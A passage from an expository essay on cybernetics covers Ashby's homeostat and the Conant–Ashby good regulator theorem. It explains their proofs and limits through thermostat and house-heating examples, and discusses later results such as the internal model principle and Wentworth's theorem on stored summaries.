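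The homeostat can also grow used to a disturbance. Ashby repeatedly moved magnet 1 through the same angle. Whenever this drove magnet 2 past its limit, the switch stepped to another setting, until it reached one that passed on little of the movement. Magnet 2 therefore responded less to the same push. Animals habituate too, and Ashby proposed that habituation is a by-product of ultrastability, because large responses, unlike small ones, tend to destroy the conditions that produce them.

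### "Instead of building a special machine"

In a letter of November 1946, Alan Turing advised Ashby to run his experiments on the ACE, the digital computer Turing was then designing, "instead of building a special machine" (Turing, 1946). Part of his reasoning, printed in *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018), was that the ACE could model any other machine if given suitable instructions, so it could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them in the way Ashby described. After the homeostat was running, Ashby wrote to Turing that he thought the ACE could imitate it, according to the Archives Hub catalogue.

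Greif sees a reason for building a physical machine anyway. Turing was mainly interested in what happens inside a self-contained system, while Ashby wanted to know how a system copes with changing surroundings. A physical machine can meet interference that no programmer wrote in, such as the glass fibre.

Jill Ashby recalls that *The Herald*'s front page gave the homeostat more prominence than the naming of Prince Charles. In January 1949, *Time* called the machine "the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man".

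Scientists were less enthusiastic when Ashby presented the machine in 1952 at the ninth Macy conference, one of a series of meetings in the United States at which cybernetics took shape. Jill Ashby quotes Ezequiel Di Paolo and Inman Harvey, who say the audience was sceptical and reacted as if to a sleight of hand, because learning seemed too complex to rest on random, undirected mechanisms. Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on the gun predictor, said the machine might be a beautiful replica of something, but he could not tell what, and he doubted that it had any relation to the nervous system.

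The neurophysiologist Grey Walter, who worked with Ashby most Thursdays, was friendlier but teased him. In *The Living Brain* (1953), Walter compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

### Blind search and the time it takes

The audience's doubts about randomness had some basis. When a setting fails, the uniselector moves to the next position, regardless of how the last one failed. Ashby also conceded that if the machine adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it starts again as though the first adaptation had never happened. A child who learns what two times three is does not forget two times two. The homeostat also doesn't improve gradually, as a puppy does when it learns to stand, but goes straight from complete failure to complete success.

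The homeostat can also fail to avoid a trap. Ashby imagined a relay that did nothing until the magnets passed through one particular position, and then released a spring that dragged them away from the centre. The homeostat would not avoid that position, because nothing goes wrong until the spring has already been released.

Ashby replied that animals have the same weakness. A pike separated from minnows by a sheet of glass gets no warning before it charges and hits the glass. Ashby was trying to copy the brain, not outdo it as the designer of a calculating machine would, so he counted shared failures as evidence that the copy was accurate. The evidence is weak because any learner that has to experience harm before it changes will fall into such traps, however it learns. People can often avoid a trap after someone describes it to them, which the homeostat cannot do.

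Ashby thought the most serious difficulty was time. Suppose a machine has 20 units, each with an even chance of being right on any trial, and all 20 must be right on the same trial. The chance of that is 1 in 2²⁰, so the search takes about a million trials on average, or 12 days at one a second. If each unit can stay right once it succeeds, the search takes about 40 trials when the units search one after another, and about six when they all search at once.

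The gap widens very quickly with size. Ashby calculated that a thousand variables, each with the same even chance of becoming stable each second, would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries to become stable all at once. If they became stable one after another, it would take about half an hour. (Ashby wrote eight minutes, apparently because he multiplied by the chance where his formula divides by it.) He also tested random tables of connections by hand, and the results suggested that large systems assembled at random are rarely stable. So the designer has to specify very little about an ultrastable system, but a large one in which everything affects everything else will in practice never finish its search.

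Ashby solved this by dividing the system. He cited an experiment in which an experimenter gave a sea anemone pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on the same side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials the anemone rejected the paper. When the experimenter switched to the other side of the mouth, it accepted paper again until that side had learned too. Each side adapted without disturbing the other's adaptation.

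The parts of an animal can't be completely separate, because they have to work together. Whether a movement of the tongue is right depends on what the teeth are doing. In the later chapters of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby therefore turned to systems whose parts affect each other at some times and not at others, so that one part can adapt without upsetting the rest.

This helps only if there is a way to check whether each part's own setting is right. In the original homeostat there often isn't, since a neighbour's bad setting alone can push a unit's magnet past its limit. The unit's own switch then steps as well, and may discard a value that would have worked. Machine learning researchers later called this the credit assignment problem, and dividing the machine into parts does not solve it where the parts depend on each other.

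### Robots that look for light

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby suggested that a mobile ultrastable machine with suitable limits would seek out bright places, or red ones if its sensor had a red filter. Few people followed this up, and Di Paolo remarked in 2006 that there were still "not many ultrastable robots around".

One of the exceptions was his own work from 2000, in which he used artificial evolution to produce simulated robots that steered toward a light and whose artificial neurons stayed internally stable. Each neuron's activity served as an essential variable, and when it rose too high or fell too low, the neuron's connections could change. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, so that a robot using its old wiring would turn the wrong way. The robot became unstable, its connections began to change, and it eventually approached the light again.

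The robots had evolved with their sensors the normal way round, so they had not inherited a solution to the swap. But the rule for changing connections responds only to each neuron's activity, not to the light, so a robot could in principle have settled into a state that kept its neurons stable while it sat in the dark. The robots recovered because evolution had selected for approaching the light and for internal stability together, which made the two likely to occur together after the swap as well.

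Battle (2015) built a physical version, described in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. It has two homeostat units, each driving one motor, connected only through the robot's movement. Four photocells measure the direction and brightness of a single lamp. If the light falls below a minimum, or a motor unit gets stuck at its extreme, the robot switches to new, random connection strengths. It checks every three seconds, and Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted for a minute.

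The robot found many stable settings, but in many of them it simply spun on the spot, which easily keeps the light level constant. Battle was more interested in a setting that made the robot circle the lamp in reverse about once every 6.7 seconds. Both behaviours satisfied the limits equally well, so the robot's mechanism did not favour circling.

The robot also relied on two other programs. One returned it to a set distance whenever it strayed too far, and the other reversed it when it hit the lamp. The robot's computer simulated its two homeostat units by solving Ashby's equation step by step. Turing was right that a digital machine could do the homeostat's job, although the motors, the floor and the lamp were physical rather than simulated.

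### Does the homeostat have a model?

The homeostat has a goal in the same sense as the thermostat, and the case for saying so is a little stronger under Bennett's unity condition. The homeostat can restore stability through many different wirings, so "it returns the magnets to the centre" unites cases that no single wiring covers. A critic could answer that the stepping switch covers them all. Either way, the goal comes from outside the machine. Ashby described a device that keeps its input between 0 and 10. If that input is 5a − 20, where a is some quantity, the device will hold a between 4 and 6. If someone changes the input to 5a + 5, the same device will hold a between −1 and 1.

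Whether the homeostat has a model depends on what "model" means. After it has adapted, its switch positions reflect what it is connected to. In the two-unit example, if the pair is stable and one cross-connection is set to 2, the other must be below ½. The setting therefore carries some information about the surroundings, though not much, since any value below ½ would have worked. It might form part of a model in the loose sense of a mapping, which is the sense that matters for the good regulator theorem.

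The homeostat does not meet the stricter senses. A uniselector position determines how the machine responds to its surroundings but does not describe them. It can therefore be unsuitable but not false, unlike a heating controller's stored estimate of how fast a room warms. The homeostat also cannot predict what a setting will do, so it can reject a bad one only after trying it.

Ashby considered the homeostat a model of a brain together with its surroundings, and Bigelow questioned this. A machine can be a model of something else without containing a model of anything.

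Suppose a thermostat has a uniselector that steps to a new setting whenever the metal strip stays far from the set point for too long. If someone has reversed the heater's connection, stepping is the right response and will eventually restore control. If someone is holding ice against the strip, the wiring is fine, but the strip stays cold however long the heater runs, so the uniselector steps and discards a good setting. The slow loop responds the same way to both faults because it detects only that a variable has left its limits. To tell the faults apart, the thermostat would need more evidence, perhaps from a second sensor across the room, and some way of working out which fault would produce those readings.

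## The Conant–Ashby theorem: what it says and what it proves

The homeostat tries one setting after another and has no description of what it is connected to. Ashby also studied the limits on regulators of every kind. Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator can cancel only as many different disturbances as it has different responses, so a press photographer whose twenty subjects each need a different setting needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds an allowance for buffering, such as thick walls that absorb part of a disturbance before any regulator acts.

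The law sets a minimum number of responses but doesn't specify what a regulator needs to choose the right one. Engineers often began by modelling the system they wanted to control, and regarded this as one method among several. In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby set out to prove that modelling was necessary. They hoped to reassure designers that time spent on models was not wasted, and to establish what a brain must do to keep an organism alive.

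### A house with a heater and a cooler

In the proof, S is the set of events in the system, R is the set of events in the regulator, and Z is the set of possible outcomes. When a hunter fires at a pheasant, for example, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, and Z contains a hit and a miss. The outcome depends only on the events in R and S, and a function ψ (psi) gives the outcome of each combination, written Z = ψ(R, S).

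A simpler case is a house with a heater and a cooler. Each day the weather outdoors, S, is cold, mild or hot, with a probability of 1/3 each. The controller's action, R, is to heat, do nothing or cool. The function ψ is then a table of nine outcomes:

| | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat** | comfortable | too hot | too hot |
| **Do nothing** | too cold | comfortable | too hot |
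| **Cool** | too cold | too cold | comfortable |

The probabilities p(R|S) describe the controller's behaviour as the chance of each action in each kind of weather. Suppose the controller always does the right thing on mild and hot days, but on cold days it heats half the time, at random, and otherwise does nothing. The house is comfortable 5/6 of the time and too cold 1/6 of the time. The entropy of the outcomes is 5/6 × log₂(6/5) + 1/6 × log₂ 6, or about 0.65 bits.

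Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), after considering other measures, such as whether the outcome always belongs to a set of good ones. They called a regulator optimal if it makes H(Z) as low as possible.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that, in the simplest optimal regulator, a mapping h from system events (S) to regulator actions (R) determines what the regulator does. The mapping assigns exactly one action to each system event, though several events may share an action. In the house example, the weather alone determines what the controller does.

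Most of the proof is a lemma that under an optimal regulator each system event leads to only one outcome. Suppose that, given some event s, the regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which produces outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which produces a different outcome z₂. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other makes one outcome more likely and the other less likely by the same amount. In one of the two directions, the shift makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.

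The entropy falls because the two probabilities move apart while their sum, c, stays fixed. If one of them is p, together they contribute −p log p − (c − p) log(c − p) to the entropy. The slope is log((c − p)/p), which is positive when p is less than c/2 and negative when p is greater. The contribution is therefore greatest when the two probabilities are equal, and shrinks as they move apart.

The controller in the example produces two outcomes on cold days, comfortable and too cold. Comfortable is already the more likely outcome overall, so the shift should be towards heating. If the controller heats on three-quarters of cold days instead of half, the house is comfortable 11/12 of the time and the entropy drops to about 0.41 bits. If it heats on every cold day, the house is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

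The lemma still allows some randomness. Suppose the house has a gas heater and an electric one that warm it equally well, and the controller tosses a coin on cold days to choose between them. The outcome is the same either way, so the entropy is zero and the controller is optimal. Conant and Ashby's second step removes the coin toss. For each system event, the designer picks one of the actions the regulator might take and gives it a probability of 1, which leaves H(Z) unchanged. The simplest regulator, in their sense, has no such randomness, so its behaviour is a mapping from S to R.

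This helps designers because, as Conant and Ashby pointed out, they need only search the mappings from conditions to actions to find the best regulator. A controller with three actions can randomise among them in infinitely many ways, but there are only 3³ = 27 mappings from three kinds of weather to three actions.

### The cow and the thermostat

A year earlier, Conant's *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969) had distinguished two types of regulator. An error-controlled regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to a change in the quantity it regulates. A cause-controlled regulator responds to whatever is about to change that quantity. For example, a heating system with an outdoor thermometer can raise its output when the weather turns cold, before the rooms cool.

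Conant and Ashby illustrated the difference with a cow. When its blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is error control, which cannot begin until the blood has cooled. But if ice-cold air blows past a cow with a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain, the recorder shows the temperature there rising without falling first. The nervous system has detected the cold at the skin and responded before any error occurred, so the error-controlled reflex serves only as a reserve.

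Conant and Ashby called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", because it can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. Ashby had explained why in a passage reprinted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). An error-controlled regulator gets information about disturbances only through the error. If it succeeded completely, the error would always be zero, and the regulator would have no information about the disturbances.

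The argument is sound for a quantity that has to stay perfectly constant, but few regulators need to achieve that, and the entropy depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. If every tenth of a degree counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is well above zero. If everything from 19 to 21 °C counts as "comfortable", the entropy is zero, even though the thermostat responds only to errors too small to matter. Ashby's essential variables only have to stay within limits, so by his own earlier standard, error control can succeed completely.

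But cause control responds only to the causes it has sensors for. A controller that relies on an outdoor thermometer alone will not respond to an open window, a hot oven or a heater that has lost half its power. An ordinary thermostat responds to all of these, because they change the temperature of the room. The cow has both kinds of regulation, which is better than having either alone.

### Does the theorem cover thermostats?

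Conant and Ashby said they would mainly consider cause control, but they later remarked that the theorem applies equally well to error control, where the regulator is a model in a weaker sense. If so, the theorem should apply to a room thermostat, though that depends on what S is.

Suppose that S is the weather, as in the house above. An ordinary thermostat does not sense the weather. Its heater goes on and off many times on a single cold day, so the weather does not determine the heater's action and there is no mapping from S to R. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), by Harwood, gives a thermostat as the archetypal example of the set-up, but this thermostat measures outdoor temperature fluctuations, which makes it a cause-controlled regulator, unlike most household thermostats.

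Suppose instead that S is the temperature of the thermostat's metal strip. This temperature determines the thermostat's action except in the dead band, where the action also depends on the switch's last position. Conant and Ashby allowed variables to include earlier events, so S can include that position, which gives a mapping from S to the action. But the heater warms the strip, so changing the thermostat's rule also changes how often each temperature occurs. The proof of the lemma requires the probabilities of the system's events to stay fixed when the regulator's behaviour changes, so it fails for a feedback loop.

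Almost any device that works without randomness has such a mapping, however badly it regulates. For example, a thermostat with its heater connection reversed still has exactly one action for every combination of temperature and switch position, but it drives the room to an extreme temperature.

Commenters raised similar objections to Harwood's later post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. One could not think of a practical system that fitted the 1970 set-up, which does not include time. In that set-up, the outcome has no effect on the system, and the regulator gets no information about it. The commenter wrote that a room thermostat regulates temperature "without modelling or learning anything", and so falls outside the theorem, along with the rest of control theory.

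Harwood replied that the set-up is a toy model, which can be imagined as repeating at every time step with no memory of previous outcomes. Harwood added that a regulator that knows how actions lead to outcomes does not need to observe those outcomes. For systems that change continuously, Harwood recommended the internal model principle, a separate result from control theory. Harwood was interested in what optimal behaviour looks like in general, and readily agreed that the theorem is of little use for building thermostats. That interest is reasonable, but limiting the theorem to it means giving up the claim that made the theorem famous, which was about every good regulator.

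### Is a mapping a model?

The mathematician John Baez got stuck reading the 1970 paper, and in 2016 he published his own guess at what its theorem was. *Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), a reply to Baez, separates two questions that the 1970 paper's title combines: whether a regulator has knowledge of the system, and whether that knowledge takes the form of a model.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, was blunter in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calling the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. When people make a model, they usually reconstruct a system's variables or structure from some information about it. Wentworth argued that Conant and Ashby had proved only that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it first works out the system's state and then chooses its action from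 that, though it may never actually work out the state.

One controller for a house might simulate the weather, the walls and the air in every room, and then switch on the heater. Another might have a metal strip outdoors that closes one switch when it is cold and another when it is hot. If both heat on cold days, cool on hot days and do nothing on mild ones, they have the same mapping h and, under the theorem, they are the same regulator. They are also equally simple, because Conant and Ashby's "simplest" excludes only randomness, not extra parts.

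Wentworth also objected that a regulator could be an identity function, which outputs its input unchanged, and still count as a model of a very complex system. This objection is partly fair. A perfect copy of the system's state does carry all the information about that state. But the regulator in the 1970 proof receives the state as input and does nothing to work it out, so a wire carrying a weather station's readings would also count as a model.

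The opposite extreme, a regulator that never acts, is worse. Suppose a deep cellar stays comfortable in all weathers if nobody heats or cools it. Its simplest optimal regulator does nothing on cold, mild and hot days alike. This is still a mapping, since it assigns one action to each kind of weather. By the theorem's standard, a disconnected switch is therefore a model of the weather, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at it.

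Conant and Ashby might have answered that a homomorphism can lose detail, and that a constant one loses all of it. But in their summary they described the best regulator as isomorphic with the system, and an isomorphism loses no detail. The condition in the paper is ρ(i) = h(σ(i)), where i is an input that the system and the regulator share, σ(i) is the system's response and ρ(i) is the regulator's. This allows h to assign the same action to many different system events. The condition also relates only the responses of the system and the regulator, and does not require their inner states to correspond step by step.

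The word "every" in the title also needs a qualification. A controller that chooses between two equally good heaters by tossing a coin is optimal, but its actions are not a mapping of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that such regulators exist and called them all "unnecessarily complex". The word "good" means optimal. A controller that achieves 0.1 bits of entropy when zero is possible may be good enough for its owner, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

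### Low entropy without comfort

The commenter on Harwood's post objected that a regulator can achieve the lowest entropy and still miss its target, because entropy measures only how constant the outcomes are. This isn't a problem in the house with a heater and a cooler, because comfort is the only outcome the controller can produce every day, but it becomes a serious one if we remove the cooler.

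On hot days the house is now too hot whatever the controller does. A sensible controller heats on cold days and does nothing on mild ones, so the house is comfortable 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of the time and too hot 1/3 of the time. The entropy is about 0.92 bits, the lowest possible without a cooler. A perverse controller does nothing on cold days and heats on mild and hot ones, so the house is too cold 1/3 of the time, too hot 2/3 of the time and never comfortable. The entropy is again about 0.92 bits. Both controllers are optimal and deterministic, so by the theorem both are models of the weather.

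The perverse controller also shows that when the goal is low entropy, the best action in one kind of weather depends, oddly, on what happens in the others. Given that the controller leaves the house cold on cold days, it can lower the entropy by overheating the house on mild days, because "too hot" is already a common outcome. Keeping it comfortable on those days would add a third outcome and raise the entropy to 1.58 bits.

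Conant and Ashby knew that very different sets of outcomes could have the same lowest entropy. They assumed that this did not happen because, they said, it would complicate the proof without affecting it in any essential way. They were right about the proof, since Harwood's later version does not need the assumption. But the cases they excluded include those in which one optimal regulator is useful and another is useless.

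### What the regulator can see

The 1970 paper begins with a regulator that receives information about the disturbances, perhaps indirectly. In the proof, however, the regulator's behaviour is p(R|S), a separate set of probabilities for each event in the system. This is possible only if the regulator can tell all those events apart. Wentworth complained that the paper describes one problem and then solves an easier one without mentioning the change.

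He thought this part was easy to repair. If the regulator receives only some input, X, but S can be worked out exactly from X, the proof still holds and the regulator's action is still a mapping of S. This is an improvement, because the regulator can now use readings from an outdoor thermometer and a barometer instead of observing the weather directly. But real regulators rarely have inputs that determine everything relevant.

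Harwood dealt with those cases in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. In one example, the system's state is a string of ten bits and the regulator can observe only the first five. The outcome may also depend partly on chance. Harwood proved that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy and no needless randomness still takes one definite action for each input, and takes the same action for any two inputs that give the same posterior distribution over the system's states.

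For example, a controller might receive a daily forecast instead of measuring the weather directly. Suppose that forecasts of "frost" and "snow" both mean a 90 per cent chance of a cold day and a 10 per cent chance of a mild one. A good controller then does the same thing after either forecast. It behaves as if it had calculated the probabilities and acted on them alone.

This comes closer to what people normally mean by a model, since the action depends on what the evidence implies about hidden facts. But the controller may contain no probabilities. If someone has wired the "frost" and "snow" signals to the same switch, it will behave exactly like a controller that calculates probabilities. Harwood says that the result, like the 1970 theorem, is about behaviour and not structure. Later work has therefore largely repaired one defect, the assumption of full observation, but it has not shown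 that a controller that behaves as if it has a model must contain one.

### The case for the theorem

Conant and Ashby were more careful in the body of the paper than in its title. They listed their assumptions, conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and said that the match between regulator and system might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", without anyone building a model on purpose. They also noted that the probabilities of the system's events have to stay roughly constant. If these drift slowly, the best mapping changes too, and the regulator needs what they called a time-varying model.

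On this modest reading the theorem has some substance, especially when combined with the law of requisite variety. In the house with a heater and a cooler, each kind of weather needs a different action. The mapping h then has to be one-to-one, and someone who can see only the controller can tell whether the day is cold, mild or hot, which is 1.58 bits of information. If a controller has to respond differently to many conditions, its actions must carry a lot of information about them. The cellar is an exception because its walls alone keep the temperature steady. So regulation requires a correspondence between regulator and system to the extent that the system needs different actions at different times.

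The choice of entropy also has a defence. We can attach a string of coin tosses to each outcome, with none for the best outcome and more for worse ones. An outcome with three tosses then adds three bits of entropy, so keeping the average number of these bits low is the same as maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. In the house without a cooler, this would favour the sensible controller over the perverse one.

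The trick shows that entropy can express more than constancy, but it doesn't repair the original proof. The coin tosses make the final outcome depend on something other than R and S, which the proof rules out. The average number of tosses also omits the uncertainty about which outcome will occur, which Conant and Ashby's H(Z) includes.

Wentworth's version is simpler because it drops entropy and uses expected utility from the start. For each state of the system, the regulator takes the action with the most valuable result, and where two actions tie it always takes the same one. Its actions are then a mapping of the system's states. The theorem still holds in this form and no longer favours the perverse controller, but it is close to a truism. It means that a regulator which knows the system's state can do the best thing in each state without choosing at random.

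Wentworth later proved a different theorem, showing that some regulators do have to store a model. The Santa Fe Institute included the 1970 paper in a collection of foundational papers on complex systems, with a commentary by the physicist James Crutchfield. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield reexamines the paper in light of later work on information and chaos, and describes current complex-systems research as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics.

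### From the title to the brain

Conant and Ashby were the first to stretch the result. They compared studying the brain to studying the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right, but engineers now know enough about pumps to measure how well it works. They thought the theorem would likewise found a "theoretical neurology". They considered the question of whether the brain models its environment closed, because "it must". In the summary they added that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models.

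The proof does not support that conclusion. It does not cover learning, because it compares finished regulators without considering how they came about. It also assumes that the regulator can distinguish every relevant state of the world, which no brain can do. Even if a brain met all the conditions, the proof would show only that it responds to each state of the world in one definite way. There may be good evidence that brains build models of their surroundings, but it would have to come from experiments.

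Later authors have often repeated the title in stronger words. *On Controllability of AI* takes it at face value, along with the claim that modelling is necessary. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) gives the theorem as the claim that every good regulator "must contain a good approximation" of the system. In Conant and Ashby's title, the regulator is a model, which a mapping between its actions and the system's might at least roughly justify. To contain an approximation, a regulator would need something inside it that stands for the system, and the proof does not cover what is inside the regulator.

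Others have been more cautious. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the headline claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says Conant and Ashby's paper inspired many people, but that its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. A reader of Harwood's explanation worried that much of the work citing the theorem might rely on its title, and that nobody had checked the proof.

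According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), some people argue that any system that regulates its environment well must contain a model of it, and that containing a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. The paper rejects the second step because the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulating well, not a sufficient condition for being conscious. It adds that nobody concludes from a thermostat's success that it is conscious.

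That objection is right, although a few philosophers take the thermostat's experience seriously. But *From Maps to Metabolism* accepts the first step entirely, and says that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". The theorem could support this only in the sense that the thermostat's actions depend on the temperature in a definite way. A thermostat with its heater connected in reverse also has a model in that sense, and so does a pan of water that boils at 100 °C.

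## Later theorems: when a regulator must carry a model

Conant and Ashby's proof treats a regulator as a table of responses, with no memory and no passage of time. Later theorems add both, and some show that a regulator has to store something about the world. A thermostat with a memory is a simple example of such a regulator.

### A thermostat that adds up its errors

Suppose the temperature of a room, T, follows this equation:

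dT/dt = −0.1(T − Tₒᵤₜ) + u

Here Tₒᵤₜ is the temperature outside, and u is the heat from the heater, in degrees per hour. Each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside. The set point is 20 °C and it is 5 °C outside.

The first thermostat varies its heat smoothly, supplying u = 20 − T, or one degree per hour of warming for each degree of error. The room settles where heating balances loss, at about 18.6 °C. It cannot settle at 20 °C, because the heater would supply no heat there and the room would still lose 1.5 degrees an hour. A response ten times as strong leaves the room about 0.15 °C short, but no finite strength removes the shortfall.

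The second thermostat has a stored value, z, which rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm:

u = (20 − T) + z
dz/dt = 0.25(20 − T)

Engineers call this integral control, because z is a running total (an integral) of the error. The term 20 − T damps the system. Without it, the temperature would swing up and down for many hours. z stops changing only when the room is at exactly 20 °C. By then it has reached 1.5, which replaces the heat the room loses. Anyone who knows the equations can work out the outside temperature from z, as 20 − 10 × 1.5 = 5 °C.

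Someone could also work out the outside temperature with the first thermostat, but only from the temperature of the room, because the thermostat stores nothing. If a fault holds its error signal at zero, it supplies no heat. After the same fault, the second thermostat keeps supplying 1.5 degrees an hour, which is right as long as it stays 5 °C outside. It holds a model of the outside in the limited sense that it has stored a value that depends on the outside temperature and can use it without further readings.

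This also gets around Ashby's argument that a perfectly successful error-controlled regulator would have no information about disturbances. The total of past errors remains after the error disappears. Control isn't perfect from the start, because the room is still too cold while z builds up.

It is less clear what z represents. If the heater loses half its power, z rises to 3 and the room returns to 20 °C. The same calculation now puts the outside temperature at −10 °C, though it is still 5 °C. An open window that doubles the heat loss has the same effect. The stored value z is the heater setting the room currently needs, for whatever reason, and it indicates the outside temperature only if nothing else has changed.

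### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a general result about such controllers, the internal model principle. They proved it for linear systems, in which effects add up and stay in proportion to their causes. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), Wonham restated it as two claims for a wider class of systems.

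The first claim is that a controller that uses error feedback and regulates perfectly must contain a model of whatever generates the disturbances or the changing target. Regulation is perfect if the error eventually reaches zero and stays there. Error feedback means that the outside world affects the controller only through the error, so the controller runs by itself when the error is zero. The second claim is that the controller must have both error feedback and the model if its perfect regulation is also robust, meaning that it survives modest changes in the system's physical constants.

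A controller with an outdoor thermometer can hold the room at exactly 20 °C without storing anything, by supplying u = 0.1(20 − Tₒᵤₜ). But it is not robust, because if the insulation deteriorates and the heat-loss constant rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the room settles at 17.5 °C. The integral thermostat returns the room to 20 °C, with z at 1.8.

The principle requires a copy of the disturbance's dynamics, the rule by which the disturbance changes over time. In the integral thermostat, this copy is simple enough to miss. A constant outside temperature follows the rule dTₒᵤₜ/dt = 0, and the stored value z follows the same rule, dz/dt = 0, when the error is zero. The errors set the value of z, which then stays constant like the outside temperature.

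Other kinds of disturbance need other copies in the controller. If the outside temperature falls by one degree an hour, the integral thermostat leaves the room 0.4 °C too cold. If the outside temperature swings by 5 °C either side of its average every day, the room's temperature swings by about 0.4 °C either side of the set point. To remove this daily swing, an engineer can add an oscillator with a 24-hour period to the controller. The error adjusts the size and timing of the oscillation, which then continues by itself in step with the weather.

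None of this requires a copy of the room. The rule for z does not include the room's size, its insulation or the heater's power. The same kind of integrator could regulate an oven, although an engineer might have to adjust the damping.

Bacteria also use integral control, so if integral control is enough for a model, they have models. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives the example of chemotaxis, by which bacteria move toward chemicals that attract them. When the concentration of an attractant rises to a new constant level, a bacterium such as *E. coli* changes how often it tumbles, then returns to its original rate.

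An ordinary on-off thermostat falls outside the principle because it lets the temperature drift up and down instead of holding it at exactly 20 °C. *The Algorithmic Regulator* points out that the versions for nonlinear systems need extra assumptions, and that no complete counterpart with the same guarantees is generally available. Wonham wrote that the principle "crudely represents only a primitive 'intelligence'", and left learning and problem-solving as open questions.

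### A bicycle spring and a rock

Even in a precise theorem, the definition of "model" can be too loose. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani describes riding a bicycle with a suspension spring over bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The terrain is the outside world, the frame is the plant, the spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Each height of the terrain gives the spring a different length. Thobani argues that this system satisfies all of Wonham's conditions, so the spring has an internal model of the terrain.

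Thobani thinks this conclusion is wrong. The spring's length matches the terrain only because the terrain is pushing on it, and the spring does not use its length to predict the terrain. If someone lifts the wheel off the ground, the match disappears.

A defender of the principle could require the controller to keep matching the outside world without being in contact with it. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave throws the rock up the beach for good if it is high, or drags it to the seabed if it is low. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as regular radioactive emissions. The height of every later wave can be worked out from the rock's position and the state of its clock, so the rock models the waves by the formal definition, even though no later wave moves it.

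Thobani answers that nobody could use this model, because picking out the right groups of rock states would take an infinitely long list. That seems too strong here, since somebody who could count the clock's ticks would need only a short rule, such as "if the rock is on the beach and the count is even, the wave is high". But then the person would be making the prediction, and the rock still wouldn't use it.

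Thobani suggests that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The integral thermostat comes closer to this than the spring or the rock, because its stored value, z, drives the heater. Resetting z from 1.5 to 0 while the room is at 20 °C makes the room cool to about 19 °C over the next two hours and then recover as z builds up again. However, the only prediction we could reasonably attribute to the thermostat is that the room will go on needing the same amount of heat. It cannot compare what would happen with the window open and with it shut.

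### Storing a summary for a later task

The integral thermostat has only one task, so storing one number is enough. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth asked what a regulator must store before its task is set.

Suppose a controller looks after the water pipes in an empty house. In the afternoon it receives one of four forecasts: "frost", "snow", "cloud" or "rain". It can store a summary of the forecast but can't look at the forecast again. In the evening it learns whether draining the pipes that night would cost £30 or £70. If the pipes freeze with water in them, the damage costs £100. The controller should therefore drain them whenever the percentage chance of freezing is higher than the cost of draining in pounds.

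| Forecast | Chance of freezing | If draining costs £30 | If draining costs £70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frost" or "snow" | 90% | drain | drain |
| "Cloud" | 50% | drain | leave |
| "Rain" | 10% | leave | leave |

If draining always cost £30, the controller could store a single bit, "drain" or "leave". Because the price may also be £70, the controller has to distinguish "cloud" from "frost". It never needs to distinguish "frost" from "snow", since both give the same probability of freezing. So the smallest summary that always leads to the best decision has three possible values, one for each probability of freezing.

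In the general theorem, a regulator receives some data, stores a summary and later receives more data, which can include its task. As in Harwood's theorem, if two sets of early data give the same posterior, the same action is best for both, so storing the difference would waste memory. Wentworth assumes a set of tasks rich enough that if the posteriors differ, the best actions differ for at least one task. A regulator that stored the same summary for both sets of data would get that task wrong. The summary must therefore match the posterior exactly, though it can use any code.

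A regulator must carry a model only if four conditions hold. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions, the information has to arrive at different times, storage has to be as small as possible, and the later tasks have to be varied enough. An ordinary thermostat does not meet these conditions, because it has a single task and responds to each temperature reading as it arrives.

Wentworth's theorem comes much closer than the 1970 theorem to showing that a regulator needs a model, because it concerns what the regulator stores and not just what it does. But it determines only which differences the regulator must record. In the example, the three summaries could be "90 per cent", "50 per cent" and "10 per cent", or they could be "drain at either price", "drain only at £30" and "never drain". Both sets contain the same information, although the first describes the world and the second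 gives instructions. If the price could be any whole number of pounds from £1 to £99, a full list of instructions would determine the probability to within about one percentage point.

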